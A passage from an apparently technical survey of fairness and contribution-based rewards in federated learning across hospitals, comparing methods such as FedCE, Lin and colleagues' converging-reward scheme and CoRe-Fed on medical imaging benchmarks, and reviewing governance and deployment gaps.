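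The tests used eye images from six sources and prostate MRI scans from six hospitals. The model outlined structures in the images, and the table gives its Dice score, which is 100 if the outline matches the doctor's exactly.

| Method | Eye images, average | Eye images, weakest source | Prostate, average | Prostate, weakest hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 86.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 | 84.6 |
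| Plain averaging | 78.3 | 40.8 | 87.8 | 83.9 |
| q-fair learning | 80.9 | 44.7 | 88.0 | 84.3 |
| CFFL | 79.8 | 41.1 | 87.5 | 82.1 |
| Cosine gradient | 78.0 | 33.8 | 87.7 | 83.5 |
| FedCE (multiplied) | 83.1 | 57.3 | 88.3 | 85.7 |

FedCE was the best joint method in every column. It raised the score of the weakest eye source, which had unusual images, by 16 points over plain averaging. But that source scored 22 points higher when it trained alone, so it would have had good reason to leave. Three of the six sources did better alone. Giving the weakest source more weight in a common model was not enough. It needed its own model, such as one fine-tuned on its own patients, as in FedCMC.

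FedCE's contribution scores were more convincing. Their correlation with leave-one-out scores was 0.95 for the eye images and 0.93 for the prostate scans, while the correlation between data size and leave-one-out scores was −0.40 and 0.03. A consortium could therefore give all its members the same model and use FedCE's scores to decide additional payments. However, the tests had only six participants, and leave-one-out undervalues hospitals with overlapping data.

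Paying hospitals based on these scores would require trusting them, because each hospital calculates its own contribution and reports it to the server. Jiang and colleagues tested free riders that repeated a single image, and a separate score identified them within ten rounds, but the study left attackers and noisy data to future work. A hospital with scrambled labels would probably get a high contribution score, since its updates point in an unusual direction and the model trained by the other hospitals does badly on its false labels.

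### Rewards that start unequal and converge

Lin and colleagues accept that contributors should get something extra, but limit it to a head start. Their method has two phases.

1. All participants train together while the server scores how well each one's updates align with the group's. It stops when a statistical test finds no more evidence that the average scores are changing.
2. In every later round, the server draws some participants at random and sends them the latest model. The chance of being drawn is proportional to e^(ψ/β), where ψ is the participant's score and β sets how equal the chances are.

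Participants with high scores get updates more often, but everyone eventually gets one, and once the model stops improving, an old copy works as well as a new one. The first phase took about a fifth as long as the second.

Suppose the server draws one of the three hospitals in each round, and each hospital's score is its share of the total Shapley value (0.47, 0.34 and 0.19). The table shows how β affects the average age of each hospital's model, in rounds.

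| β | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 12 | 300 |

The hospitals are almost equal at β = 1, but at β = 0.05 hospital C may not receive a new model for the rest of the project. The promise of eventual equality therefore means little unless the consortium limits the delay.

On images of colorectal tissue, with 30 participants and noise added to some of their data, the worst-off participant's accuracy averaged 30% over the whole of training, compared with 13% if it had trained alone. The correlation between participants' noise levels and their losses was 0.56, compared with 0.14 for plain averaging, so participants with better data tended to get better models. But the reward was tiny, with a standard deviation in participants' accuracies of 0.14 percentage points at the setting the researchers chose. At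 β = 0.1 the standard deviation was 0.07 points, and the correlation fell to 0.02.

Such a small advantage does little harm to patients at a low-scoring hospital, but it will also do little to persuade a reluctant large hospital to join. Because the method scores hospitals by their alignment with the group, it keeps the familiar bias against those with unusual patients, which rank near the bottom. It suits a group that wants to acknowledge contributions without making anyone's diagnoses much worse. Its guarantees assume honest participants and data that don't change over time.

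### CoRe-Fed and participants that are often absent

Mukhtiar, Mahmood and Sheng (2026), in *CoRe-Fed*, use "collaborative fairness" in a different sense from the rest of the literature. They mean that the averaging should give every participant's update suitable influence, and all participants receive the same model. A participant's weight is proportional to

(1/f)^γ · σ(k·ρ)

Here f is the share of recent rounds a participant joined, and ρ is the cosine similarity between its internal representation of the data and the group's. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and γ and k are settings. Before averaging, the server also moves each participant's representation closer to the common one.

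With γ = 0.5 and k = 2, a hospital that joins one round in five and has a similarity of 0.3 gets 1.7 times the weight of one that joins every round and has a similarity of 0.9. The method therefore makes up for missed rounds, which could help a clinic with unreliable computers. But in a typical hospital consortium everyone joins every round, so the participation factor is the same for all, and the hospital with a similarity of 0.3 gets only 75% of the other's weight.

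In tests with 100 simulated participants, CoRe-Fed reached 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 68% for the next best method and 63% for q-fair learning. Mukhtiar and colleagues also report a 69% improvement in performance fairness, measured by the distance between each participant's model and the shared one, over the method with the second-best accuracy. The improvement is 26% over the rival with the smallest distance. The experiments did not examine whether rewards match contributions, so CoRe-Fed is a method for more even training and does not help a hospital that wants credit for its data.

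### Rewards in working medical federations

Mir, Abbas and Lee (2026), in *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, reviewed 38 studies from 2020 to 2024. Thirty-two addressed fairness, but only five of the 38 (13%) reported real-world clinical deployment. Neither the review nor the interviews by Kuo and colleagues document a medical federation that pays its members by contribution, though one may exist, since neither study set out to survey payments. Pandl and colleagues consider their reward pools ready for deployment and evaluation in practice, but have tested them only in simulation.

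In the review, methods that even out performance between institutions reduced the variance by 40–60% with little loss of accuracy. Methods aimed at gaps between demographic groups narrowed them by 30–70%, but often lowered accuracy by 2–8%. Only four studies looked at patients who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, though these may be the patients that a small hospital serving a minority population sees most.

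The people affected have little say in these choices. Sixteen of the 38 studies discussed governance, and only two of those explicitly included patient representatives. Mir and colleagues also note that when a federated model harms a patient, it is unclear whether the hospitals that supplied data, the developers, the server operator or the hospital that used the model is responsible. Giving hospitals unequal models would make this question harder for the server operator, which would have had a more accurate model and decided not to send it.
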